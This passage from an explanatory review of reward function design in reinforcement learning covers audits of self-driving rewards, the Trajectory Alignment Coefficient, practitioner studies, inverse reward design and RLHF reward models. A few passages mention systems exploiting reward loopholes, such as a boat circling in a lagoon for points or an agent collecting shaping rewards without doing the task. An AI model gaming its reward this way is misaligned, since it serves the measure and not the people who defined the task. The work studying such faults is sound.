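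| Crossing an intersection, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving in a crowd, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

Seven of the nine rank the crash above the parked car. (In the last row, the audit prints a crash return of −515.71, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, and only that figure fits the audit's final result.)

The 2017 reward function comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives one point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for a collision that does the maximum damage. It also subtracts 2 points if the car ends up entirely in the wrong lane, but the car can make up the loss by driving two metres.

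Two of the seven results need qualifying. One is for a racing game, which, as Knox and colleagues point out, should not be held to the safety standards of a public road. The other is for the motion planner, where Knox and colleagues assumed that the target speed stays at 60 km/h while the car is parked. The reward function penalises the gap between the car's speed and this target, which the system itself can raise or lower. If the system had lowered the target almost to zero, the parked car's return would have been about 2,290, because the car also earns points at every step for keeping its distance from other vehicles. Staying parked would then rank above the crash, but also above a successful drive.

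The two reward functions that passed the first test did badly on the second. At the intersection, driving and staying parked earn the same expected reward when the car crashes on 16.5% of drives. Each drive there is about 20 metres long, so this is one collision every 0.11 km. In the crowd, the two options are equal when the car crashes on 3.8% of drives, or once every 1.02 km.

According to Knox and colleagues, a car that crashed once every 1.02 km would crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, which implies that the drunk teenager would crash about once every 2,000 km. They assume alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober teenager would crash about once every 75,000 km. In the simple example with returns of 10 and 0, matching the drunk teenager's crash rate would require a crash return of −1,995, and matching the sober teenager's would require about −75,000.

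This comparison is rough because the human figures count only collisions reported to the police, and crowds and intersections are more dangerous than an average stretch of road. But even if each 40-metre drive through the crowd counted as a kilometre of ordinary driving, there would be about one collision every 26 km.

Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties low. A system that has just started learning crashes often, and if each crash subtracts 75,000 points, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues regard this as a training problem that should be solved without changing the task. Designers could begin with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and gradually raise it to its true value.

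The audit also looked for reward shaping. Knox's rule is that a reward function should specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly broke this rule, and two more arguably did. Their reward functions penalised cars for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead or having the turn signal on. Such penalties can discourage good driving. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

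Among the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or used a method known to be safe, such as potential-based shaping. Only one discussed the harm shaping could do. That paper reported that its racing car stayed in the middle of the track, as the reward function encouraged it to, when a different line would have been faster.

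Deciding what counts as shaping takes some judgement. One paper rewarded cars for keeping to the right-hand lane when it was free. Some US states require this by law, and there the reward measures whether the car obeys the law. Elsewhere the reward is only a hint about how to drive, which makes it shaping.

### Driving rewards since the audit

Later reviews describe many of the same habits. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that driving rewards are often poorly formulated, follow no common standard and don't account for the driving context, and it calls for a framework to validate them. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers still typically use a weighted sum of terms, and too many terms can obscure the main goal. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous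 Driving* (2026) still uses shaping, penalising cars for straying from the centre of the lane.

Anyone can test a reward function with a line or two of arithmetic, though a few recent examples can't show whether a smaller share would fail today. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives 1.5 points per unit of distance and subtracts 5 for a collision, so after four units a car has earned more than it would lose in a crash. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If these were the only rewards and a parked car earned nothing, driving would have a higher expected reward than staying parked whenever the risk of hitting someone was below 62.5%. Since the paper is about controlling rare risks, the reward function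 may not be the only thing that restrains the car.

Some newer reward functions have very few terms. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), simulated cars earn 1 point for reaching their goal and lose 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. A car that crashes and gets no further has a return of −0.75, which correctly ranks it below a parked car, whose return is 0. But the simulator lets cars continue after a collision, so a car that hits another vehicle and then reaches its goal has a return of 0.25, which ranks it above a parked car.

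*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) randomizes the size of the crash penalty for each simulated driver and includes it in what the driver observes, so that the traffic contains both cautious and reckless drivers. Each waypoint earns 0.25 points. Under the strictest setting, a driver that crashes at 15 metres per second loses 2.5 points, the value of ten waypoints. A driver that passes eleven waypoints and then crashes at that speed therefore still scores higher than a parked car if it incurs no other penalties. That may be acceptable for simulated traffic, but none of the settings would suit a real car on a long trip.

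*Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) uses AI models to write the code for the reward function and suggests judging the result by how often the trained car completes its task. A crash and a parked car both count as failures, so the success rate alone can't show whether the reward function ranks them in the wrong order.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Nearly every reward function will fail some comparison if the designer tries enough of them. To choose between two imperfect candidates, she needs to know which is closer to the stakeholder's ranking. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, expresses this closeness as a number from −1 to 1. The stakeholder compares pairs of trajectories or lotteries, and the designer works out how the reward function ranks the same pairs. The coefficient is

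$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where

- P is the number of pairs that both rank in the same order
- Q is the number of pairs that they rank in opposite orders
- X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ranks as equal
- Y₀ is the number of pairs that only the stakeholder ranks as equal

The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a statistic from 1945 for comparing two rankings. A coefficient of 1 means the rankings agree on every pair, and −1 means they disagree on every pair. The coefficient stays the same under changes that preserve the ranking, such as rescaling the rewards.

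The safe drive, the parked car, the crash and the 90/10 lottery make six pairs. With a crash return of −50, the reward function agrees with the stakeholder on five pairs and disagrees on one, since it ranks the lottery above the parked car. The coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. With a crash return of −90, the lottery and the parked car tie, so P is 5, Q is 0 and X₀ is 1:

$$\frac{5-0}{\sqrt{6 \times 5}} \approx 0.91$$

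With −91, the coefficient is 1.

A crash return of −1 also has a coefficient of 0.67, because it puts the four options in the same order as −50 does. But with −1, driving ranks above staying parked at any crash risk below 10 in 11, compared with 1 in 6 for −50. The coefficient reflects only the number of misordered pairs, not how serious each error is, so it depends heavily on which options the stakeholder compares. If we add a lottery with an even chance of a safe drive or a crash, which the stakeholder would rank just above a certain crash, the coefficient over the resulting ten pairs is 0.8 for −50 and 0.6 for −1.

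### Two studies with practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose a reward function, using 11 reinforcement learning practitioners and a game called Hungry-Thirsty. The game takes place on a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The system has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

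The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Small changes to these numbers can have large effects. Two of the reward functions in the study differed in only one number, which was 0 in the first and 1.5 in the second. Systems trained on the first averaged about 32 steps without hunger, compared with about one for systems trained on the second.

Participants watched videos of 12 trajectories and saw how an expert had supposedly ranked them. For each pair of reward functions, they then picked the one they thought better matched the expert's preferences. Every participant did this under three conditions: with only the reward functions, with each function's coefficient as well, and with both the coefficient and a chart comparing the rankings. A choice counted as a success if systems trained on the chosen function performed better than systems trained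 on the other.

| Help provided | Successful choices | Mental workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 3.19 |
| Coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Coefficient and chart | 95% | 1.83 |

Both kinds of help made a statistically significant difference to success and workload. Without help, 55% of participants did no better than chance, although three made no mistakes. Participants took about half as long on average with the coefficient alone, but this difference wasn't statistically significant, and the measured times didn't include producing the expert's ranking.

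The researchers ranked the trajectories by the number of steps without hunger instead of asking an expert, and used the same measure to decide which choices were successful. A reward function that agreed with the ranking was therefore likely to count as the right choice, and participants could do well by picking the higher coefficient. The study shows that practitioners often can't judge a reward function by reading it, even in a tiny game, and that a summary of its ranking helps. But real experts rank trajectories less consistently than a step count does, and designers rarely choose between two finished reward functions.

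Muslimani and colleagues also checked whether 12 trajectories were enough. They calculated coefficients for 54 reward functions from small samples of trajectories and compared them with coefficients based on 1,200. The average correlation was 0.83 for samples of 12 and 0.93 for samples of 25. They deliberately included poor, middling and good trajectories in each sample. A sample of similar trajectories could miss errors that affect other kinds of behaviour.

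In 2026, Muslimani and colleagues ran a more realistic study with Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. This time, one of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips by eye. Eleven practitioners had to set the reward function's eight weights themselves. All eleven saw each clip's return as they adjusted the weights, but only six also saw the coefficient.

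Systems trained on the final reward functions landed on the target in 63% of runs when the participant had seen the coefficient and in 20% when they hadn't. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups had only six and five people. Setting the weights was still slow, with participants making an average of 44 adjustments if they had the coefficient and 50 if they didn't. Systems trained on the game's standard reward function landed the craft on the target every time, so most participants had room to improve even with the coefficient.

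### Outcomes that nobody compared

A coefficient of 1 means only that the reward function and the stakeholder rank the tested pairs the same way, and a short list of pairs can miss errors. For example, the most cautious reward function in the driving audit, from the crowd-driving task, bases its collision penalty on the car's speed, whether the car hits a pedestrian or a wall. Comparing a crash, a parked car and a safe arrival can't expose this error, because "crash" covers both cases. To find it, the designer has to think of comparing hitting a pedestrian with hitting a wall at the same speed.

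Leaving an outcome out of a reward function gives it zero weight. Knox and colleagues describe a passenger whose driver brakes later than she would like, leaving her briefly unsure whether the driver has seen the danger. The car stops safely, so a reward function based on progress and collisions gives the trip full reward. The designer will discover the omission only by comparing two safe trips, one with gentle braking and one with late braking.

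Listing what a stakeholder wants and why, as in Shi and Knox's method, should reveal some of these outcomes. The method then keeps a smaller set of variables that represents the others and is easy to measure. Choosing this set requires knowing how the variables affect one another. If the designer drops braking because she believes collision figures already reflect it, the reward function again omits the passenger's discomfort.

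The stakeholder's answers may also be wrong. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient can mislead a designer if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe. For example, someone who has never been in a serious crash may say she would accept a risk that she would refuse when actually in a car.

A trained system sometimes produces an odd outcome that nobody had listed. Knox and colleagues suggest changing the trajectory just enough to remove the odd behaviour, then comparing the returns of the two trajectories. If the stakeholder considers the original worse but it has the higher return, the reward function probably encourages the behaviour. If the original has the lower return, this comparison gives no reason to blame the reward function, and the designer should look at the training instead.

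## Why good behaviour in tests does not validate a reward function

Knox describes the usual way of checking a reward function as a loop. The designer writes the function, picks a learning algorithm, trains a policy and watches what it does. If she doesn't like the behaviour, she changes the reward function and trains again. She stops when the policy behaves well. The reward function ranks all possible outcomes, but she has judged it by one trained policy. Few designers check the ranking by adding up returns for imagined outcomes.

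Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Of these, 22 (92%) had used trial and error on their latest reward function. Eighteen had watched the system after training, but only two had scored example trajectories.

Watching a policy can lead a designer to accept a misaligned reward function because the policy behaves acceptably, or to reject an aligned one because the policy behaves badly. Booth and colleagues found both errors in a very small game.

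### One reward function, several learners

The game was Hungry-Thirsty, which Muslimani and colleagues later used in their first study with practitioners. Eating removes hunger for one step, and the corners that hold food and water change between training runs. The four rewards are listed below in this order: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The stakeholder's ranking is known exactly because rewards of (0, 0, 1, 1) add up to the number of steps without hunger.

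Booth and colleagues trained systems on 5,196 reward functions, ten times each, and ranked the functions by the number of steps without hunger over all of training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the functions again. Comparing algorithms took much longer, so for that they used 107 reward functions that people had written. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau-b, the statistic behind the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

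| Change of setting | Reward functions | Agreement (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Algorithm, the other four pairs | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

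If there are no ties, a coefficient of 0.11 means two settings agree on about 56% of pairs, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

The first three rows are the weakest evidence about learning, because changing the discount factor also changes the problem. But the learning rate only sets how far the algorithm adjusts its estimates after each experience, so changing it leaves every expected return the same. If trained performance measured the quality of a reward function's ranking, the order of the 5,196 functions should have stayed much the same when the learning rate changed.

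Chance explains some of the disagreement. The rewards (−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1) gave an average of 46 steps without hunger per run with the algorithm DDQN and almost none with A2C. When Booth and colleagues repeated this comparison with 30 new training runs for each algorithm, the averages were about 28 and 3, a smaller difference but still statistically significant. Their measure also counts the early part of training, so it favours reward functions that are quick to learn from over ones that lead to good behaviour only late in training.

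For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 reward functions was (0, 0, 1, 1), the plain count of what the stakeholder wanted.

### Thirty experts and a four-by-four grid

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. The ten whose systems performed best would earn a bonus. The first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid.

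The researchers calculated the best policy for each submitted reward function, using the participant's own discount factor. They counted a reward function as valid if this policy did as well as the best policy for (0, 0, 1, 1). Because they calculated the policies instead of training them, a failure meant that something was wrong with the problem as posed. The standard was lenient, since it ignored how a reward function ranked everything below the best policy.

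Of the 30 experts' reward functions, 25 (83%) were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners. Only 14 (47%) were valid in the harder layout, where food and water were as far apart as possible.

One of these came from a participant the paper calls P23, who chose (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1). A system that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but hardly ever thirsty, so it earns almost 0.5 points per step. Suppose instead that it walks L steps to the food, eats five times, becomes thirsty and walks back. Its average reward per step is

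$$\frac{0.5L + 5 \times 1 - 0.05L}{2L + 5} = \frac{5 + 0.45L}{5 + 2L}$$

On the small grid, the shortest route between food and water is 3 steps in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest. Fetching food gives an average reward of about 0.58 when the route is 3 steps and 0.39 when it is 9. The system therefore does best by fetching food in the easiest layout and by staying at the water and going hungry in the hardest. If P23 had trained only in easy layouts, the system could have behaved perfectly every time. Comparing the rewards for steady drinking and for feeding trips would have exposed the error in the reward function without any training.

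The researchers also recorded what participants said as they worked, and found that 83% set rewards by asking how good it was to be in each state. P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, so it should earn 1, and that being both was worst, so it should earn −1. Being only hungry seemed better than being only thirsty, so P25 gave those states 0.3 and −0.35. This is a sensible ranking of the states. But a learning algorithm maximises total reward over time, and the best policy for these four values is to stand at the water drinking until time runs out.

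Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the system visits a state. One of them, P23, warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the system at the water.

Nearly all participants (97%) used shaping, although they could have succeeded by using the measure in the instructions as the reward function. Every available algorithm could learn from that reward function, (0, 0, 1, 1).

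### Two reward functions from one participant

Participants tried about four reward functions each on average. Booth and colleagues retrained systems on all of them, using three standard algorithms at fixed settings. They called a participant's final choice overfitted if another of that participant's reward functions clearly beat it with at least one of the algorithms. By this criterion, 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted. The criterion is loose, because losing with one algorithm out of three is enough. When performance is averaged over the three algorithms, the share is 46%.

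P20's two reward functions show how this can happen.

| State | Earlier attempt | Final choice | Final choice ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.1 | −5 | −0.05 |
| Only hungry | 0.1 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Only thirsty | −0.1 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 1 | 100 | 1 |

With DDQN, systems trained on the earlier attempt averaged about 28 steps without hunger per run. Those trained on the final choice averaged 0.2.

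Dividing the final reward function by 100 changes no ranking and makes it similar to the earlier attempt, yet someone who saw only these results would conclude that it described the task badly. In the calculation used for P23, both functions also give more reward for feeding trips than for staying at the water. With food nine steps away, a trip earns about 0.22 points per step under the earlier attempt, compared with 0.1 for staying. Under the final function, a trip earns about 26 points per step, compared with 15 for staying.

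The two problems are therefore much alike, and the difference in behaviour probably comes from the size of the rewards. DDQN trains a neural network to predict returns. Rewards a hundred times larger produce much larger prediction errors, which may require different settings. P20 presumably uses the larger rewards because they worked with the algorithm and settings used at the time.

This may have been reasonable in that contest, because participants had to train one good system, not design a reward function that would suit other people's algorithms. Reusing the reward function as the definition of the task is a mistake. If a researcher uses it to compare a new algorithm with the one it was tuned for, the results may reflect the tuning.

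Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help the algorithm learn. They studied a single game with a known measure of success, and most participants were students who had an hour, so the percentages may not apply to professional projects. But real tasks rarely have an agreed measure of success, which makes a faulty reward function harder to notice.

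### Starting from outcomes

Knox sketches a different procedure, but warns that nobody has yet established best practices. The designer starts with as few outcome variables as she can. For each variable, she finds a quantity that she can record at every step and that adds up to the variable's value over the whole trajectory. She combines these quantities in a weighted sum and adjusts the weights until the reward function ranks outcome distributions as she does. Then she evaluates the result, going back to an earlier step whenever she learns something new.

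Some outcome variables are easy to break into steps. Travel time increases by one unit per step, and the goal difference in a football match changes by +1 for each goal scored and −1 for each goal conceded. The peak acceleration of a car journey is harder to break up because it is a maximum rather than a sum. The designer can record how much each step raises the highest value so far. If the accelerations are 1, 3, 2 and 4, the recorded amounts are 1, 2, 0 and 1, which add up to the peak of 4. For this to work, the state has to include the highest value so far.

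Preferences between lotteries then determine the weights. Suppose each minute of a car journey subtracts 1 point, and a passenger finds a safe 30-minute trip as good as a 20-minute trip with a one in 10,000 chance of a crash at the end. The ten minutes saved must balance the added risk, so a crash must subtract 10 × 10,000 = 100,000 points. Few people would arrive at that penalty by rating how bad a crash feels on a scale from −1 to 1.

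In Hungry-Thirsty, the procedure takes a minute. The only outcome variable is the number of steps without hunger, so each step scores 1 if the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. Thirst gets no weight because it matters only as an obstacle to eating.

If a system can't learn from the resulting rewards, Knox advises adding shaping rewards in a separate function. The designer can then plot the true return and the shaped return during training. If the shaped return climbs while the true return stays flat or falls, the system is getting better at collecting shaping rewards but not at the task. With a single combined function, the designer would see only one rising line. Separate functions also let the designer phase out the shaping rewards later, or discount them differently from the true rewards.

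### A formal version of the procedure

In August 2026, Shi and Knox turned much of this sketch into a formal method for people who aren't experts in reinforcement learning. It begins with their exercise of listing objectives and asking why each one matters. They also suggest remedies for outcomes that are hard to measure. For example, if a system could cheat on one measure, the designer can add others until cheating on all of them at once would require something close to the behaviour she wants.

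The designer then shortens the list by drawing a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects, and giving each variable a measurement cost. A variable counts as covered if it is in the reward function or if all its direct causes are covered. Suppose measuring passenger discomfort requires a survey and costs 10, while its two direct causes in the graph, braking force and speed in bends, cost 2 and 3 to measure. Measuring both causes covers discomfort for 5, so the designer drops the survey. In larger graphs, the task is to find the cheapest set of variables that blocks every causal path to an outcome the designer needs to cover. Standard algorithms solve this efficiently.

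A penalty for speed in bends specifies how to give a comfortable ride, which goes against Knox's own advice to measure outcomes rather than the means of achieving them. Penalising the causes of discomfort instead of measuring discomfort itself works only while the causal graph is right. If a passenger also feels ill when the car is hot and the graph has no arrow from temperature to discomfort, the reward function leaves temperature out. A weighted sum of the causes may also combine them wrongly, for instance if passengers mind hard braking only in a bend.

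The last step sets the weights by using questions about invented trajectories. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of reward terms, and each tenfold gain in precision requires about the same number of extra questions. No question covers anything that earlier answers have settled, so the answers can't contradict one another. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means a careless answer goes unnoticed. If the passenger misreads the third question, every later question is based on her mistaken answer.

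The paper gives proofs and running-time bounds for the method but reports no experiment or user study. It assumes that the designer knows the causal links, and its questions do not include lotteries.

### Goals and rewards from non-experts

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) provides some evidence on whether people without expertise can write rewards. It compared rewards with goals, which are lists of facts that should be true when the task ends. Fifteen people watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they wrote a goal and a table of rewards meant to produce the behaviour they had seen.

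The researchers had expected goals to be easier, but 47% of the reward tables were correct, compared with 18% of the goals. People often included facts that were true for only part of the video, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. In a second version, the videos showed more clearly when facts stopped being true, and 73% of goals and 67% of rewards were correct, though only five people took part. In a third version, people gave rewards for facts without mentioning actions, and 67% of both goals and rewards were correct.

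Another 15 people had to pick the video that matched a given goal or reward table. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards. Participants still strongly preferred goals. In the main study, writing rewards took participants about 80% longer than writing goals, and they rated it as more mentally demanding.

These results look much better than those of the experts in Hungry-Thirsty, but the tasks were simpler. Nothing happened by chance, and each task had only six or seven facts to consider. More importantly, a reward table counted as correct if the behaviour in the video was optimal under it, which tests only one solution in one situation. A table of zeros would pass, because it makes every behaviour optimal. About 9% of the reward tables were correct by this test but also made other behaviour optimal. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The findings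 show that non-experts can write rewards that lead to one demonstrated behaviour, but not that those rewards rank outcomes correctly.

### Reading the written reward as evidence

People may tend to write reward functions that work only in the situations where they tested them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a system account for this by treating the written reward function as evidence of the intended one.

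"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She considers only lawns and dirt paths when she writes the reward, but the robot later encounters lava. Its terrain detector was never trained on lava and gives a meaningless reading, so the reward for crossing it is arbitrary. A robot that follows the reward literally may drive into the lava.

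Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Let r̃ be the written reward function, r\* the intended one and M̃ the training environment. Then

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[G^*(\tau)]\right)$$

The expectation is the return, measured by the intended rewards, of the behaviour that the written rewards produce in training. β sets how skilled the robot assumes the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intention.

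Suppose the training yard has a ten-step path around the grass and an eight-step path with four steps on grass. Each step subtracts 1 point, and Alice can either write a grass penalty, which sends the robot around, or leave it out, which sends the robot across. If she minds grass at 2 points a step, going around is worth −10 to her and going across is worth −16. With β = 1, she would write the penalty with a probability of 99.8%. If she doesn't mind grass, going across is worth −8, and the probability that she writes the penalty falls to 12%. A robot that started with even odds on whether she minds grass and then read the penalty would put the probability that she does at about 89%.

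By the same calculation, reading Alice's reward function doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava. The yard contains none, so each path has the same value whether the intended penalty for lava is 100 points or 0.

The robot therefore needs caution as well as uncertainty. Suppose a shortcut over one lava cell saves three steps, and the robot assigns a 1% probability to the 100-point penalty. On average the shortcut gains 3 − 1 = 2 points, so a robot that maximised the average would take it, while one that planned for the worst plausible intention would go around. In gridworld tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their method combined with cautious planning did substantially better than taking the written reward literally, even when the designer had built no detector for lava.

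Later work extends the idea. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a separate reward function for each environment and treats them all as evidence of the same intended reward. For a self-driving car, the designer could write one for clear weather and another for rain without finding one set of numbers that suits both. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the written reward is a weighted sum of features, but the intended one can take any form for which the system can estimate probabilities.

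P23's reward function fits this approach well, since it was right when food was close and wrong when it was far away. But the system needs a record of where the designer tested her rewards, and the intended reward function has to be among the candidates it considers. The exact calculation is also impractical, because it requires working out the best behaviour for every reward function the designer might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations. Caution may also make a robot take a long detour to avoid a footbridge if it has never seen one, because it has no more reason to trust the footbridge than to trust lava.

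Inverse reward design gives the system a different problem to solve, without making the written reward function aligned. To check that problem's ranking, a designer would have to examine the inferred probabilities and the rule for caution.

### What watching a system can reveal

Trial and error has one advantage over every method that starts from a list of outcomes, because a trained system can produce outcomes nobody thought to list. Few people would have thought to compare finishing a boat race with circling in a lagoon while on fire before they had seen a boat do it. Seven of the 24 practitioners in the survey by Booth and colleagues had caught a system exploiting a loophole and changed the reward function to close it. Half the participants in the Hungry-Thirsty study named a specific error before at least one of their changes, so their trials were not just guesswork.

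A designer can also search for such surprises deliberately. Booth and colleagues point to a 2021 method by Jerry He and Anca Dragan that looks for environments where the current reward function encourages the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer. For P23, such a search would ideally have found the layout with food and water in opposite corners.

Thirteen of the 24 practitioners had changed the reward function to help a system learn after it stopped improving. A lack of improvement isn't evidence that the reward function's ranking is wrong, and changes meant to help the system learn belong in a shaping function or the algorithm's settings. Changing the reward function may improve behaviour in the short term but make the function a worse definition of the task.

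A designer who finds a real loophole can still repair it poorly. In the boat race, she could subtract points for hitting the same target twice. The boat would then leave the lagoon, but it would still earn points for hitting targets and none for finishing. If she instead goes back to the list of outcomes, she'll see that it doesn't include finishing the race.

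## Reward functions learned from human judgements and automatic graders

Some outcomes, such as a clear explanation, are easy to recognise but hard to put into a formula. Chatbot developers therefore collect human comparisons between answers, train a program called a reward model to reproduce them, and use its output as the reward. For work that a computer can check, such as software, developers can use an automatic grader instead. In both cases, the reward function might not rank outcome distributions as the stakeholder does.

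### Fitting scores to choices

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, describes the usual procedure. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often people choose one answer over the other. For answers A and B, the Bradley–Terry formula is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

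Suppose reviewers choose A over B in 80 of 100 comparisons. The odds are 4 to 1, so the scores of A and B must differ by ln 4, or about 1.39. If reviewers also choose B over C 80 times in 100, the scores of A and C differ by 2.77, and the formula predicts that reviewers will choose A over C about 94% of the time.

A real reward model is a neural network that calculates a score from the text, so it can also score answers that no reviewer has compared. If it gives two answers scores of 2 and 0.5, the formula gives the first an 82% chance of being chosen. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the reviewer's actual choice, which is 0.20 if the reviewer chose the first answer and 1.70 if the second. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss.

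A reward function that fits people's choices well can still rank lotteries wrongly, because the sizes of its scores depend on how consistently people choose, not on how much risk they would accept. In the self-driving car example, suppose 99 people in 100 choose a safe drive over a parked car, and 999 in 1,000 choose a parked car over a crash. With the parked car at 0, the fitted scores are ln 99 = 4.6 for the safe drive and −ln 999 = −6.9 for the crash. Driving and staying parked then break even at a crash risk of 4.6/(4.6 + 6.9), or 40%. For a break-even risk of 1%, the crash would need a score of about −455, which means people would have to choose it over a parked car only about once in 4 × 10^197 comparisons.

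If nobody ever chooses the crash, the best-fitting penalty has no limit, so the size of the learned penalty depends on when training stops. The fitted scores match a stakeholder's ranking of lotteries only if her rate of inconsistent choices happens to track the risks she accepts. Asking her to compare lotteries directly would avoid this assumption.

Some developers also ask raters how much better the preferred answer is. According to Lambert, Meta used these ratings for Llama 2 to require a larger gap between the answers' scores when the preference was stronger, but dropped the method for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk. A strength rating gives more information than a choice alone, but it still isn't a statement about risk.

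### What a choice reveals

With robots and games, people usually compare short segments of behaviour instead of whole runs, so the learning algorithm needs an assumption about what they are judging. Most work assumes that they compare each segment's partial return, the sum of the rewards within it.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret, the amount of return that a segment's actions throw away compared with the best possible actions. If actions have certain effects, then

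$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \left(\sum r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

where V\* is the highest expected return available from a state. In the account from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, introduced earlier, people go by the bootstrapped return, which is the rewards so far plus the value they expect from the rest.

On the three-by-three grid with −1 per step, these three accounts rank the same two-step segments differently. The last column assumes that the person expects the best possible continuation.

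| Segment | Partial return | Regret (lower is better) | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the corner, two steps towards the goal | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| From the centre, two steps away from the goal | −2 | 4 | −6 |
| Beside the goal, two bumps into the edge | −2 | 2 | −3 |

All three segments tie on partial return, but the first is best by regret because it wastes no steps. The last is best by bootstrapped return because the system ends up one step from the goal, even though it has just wasted two steps. A person might well choose the first segment when asked which system moved more sensibly, and the last when asked which system she would rather have doing the job now. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the wording of the interface can influence which they judge.

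The disagreement between partial return and regret disappears for complete runs that start in the same state, provided actions have certain effects.

### What regret recovers

Knox and colleagues consider a learner that sees unlimited human choices between all possible segments. If people choose by regret, the learner can recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Matching the best policies is the weakest of the three standards discussed earlier.

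Even that can fail if people choose by partial return. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11, and −0.5 if it is 9. But someone who always chooses the higher partial return will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so we can't tell from her choices whether the risky action is worth taking.

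Occasional mistakes would reveal the difference in principle, but nobody collects enough comparisons to measure it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person chooses safety over winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11 and once in 8,100 if it is 9.

Regret solves the problem only if people judge the decision rather than its outcome. If the prize is 11, the person must prefer losing the gamble to playing safe, because gambling was the better decision. Many people will find that hard after watching a car crash, even if the risk was justified.

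Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the preferences predicted by partial return unchanged, because the constant cancels when two segments have the same length. Rewards of −1 and +1 per step on the grid therefore fit the same preferences equally well, although switching from one to the other reverses the task. Knox and colleagues report that this caused dramatic failures in their experiments. Researchers often impose a fixed run length, perhaps partly to avoid this problem.

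To find out how people actually choose, the researchers recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The task was to guide a delivery van across a ten-by-ten grid, with +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep and small penalties for road surfaces. Participants learned these values as dollar amounts, practised driving the van, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

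Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did. Its average loss on new data was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This is a modest improvement, roughly equivalent to giving the actual answer a 57% chance instead of the 54% given by partial return. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the segment that left the van in a better position.

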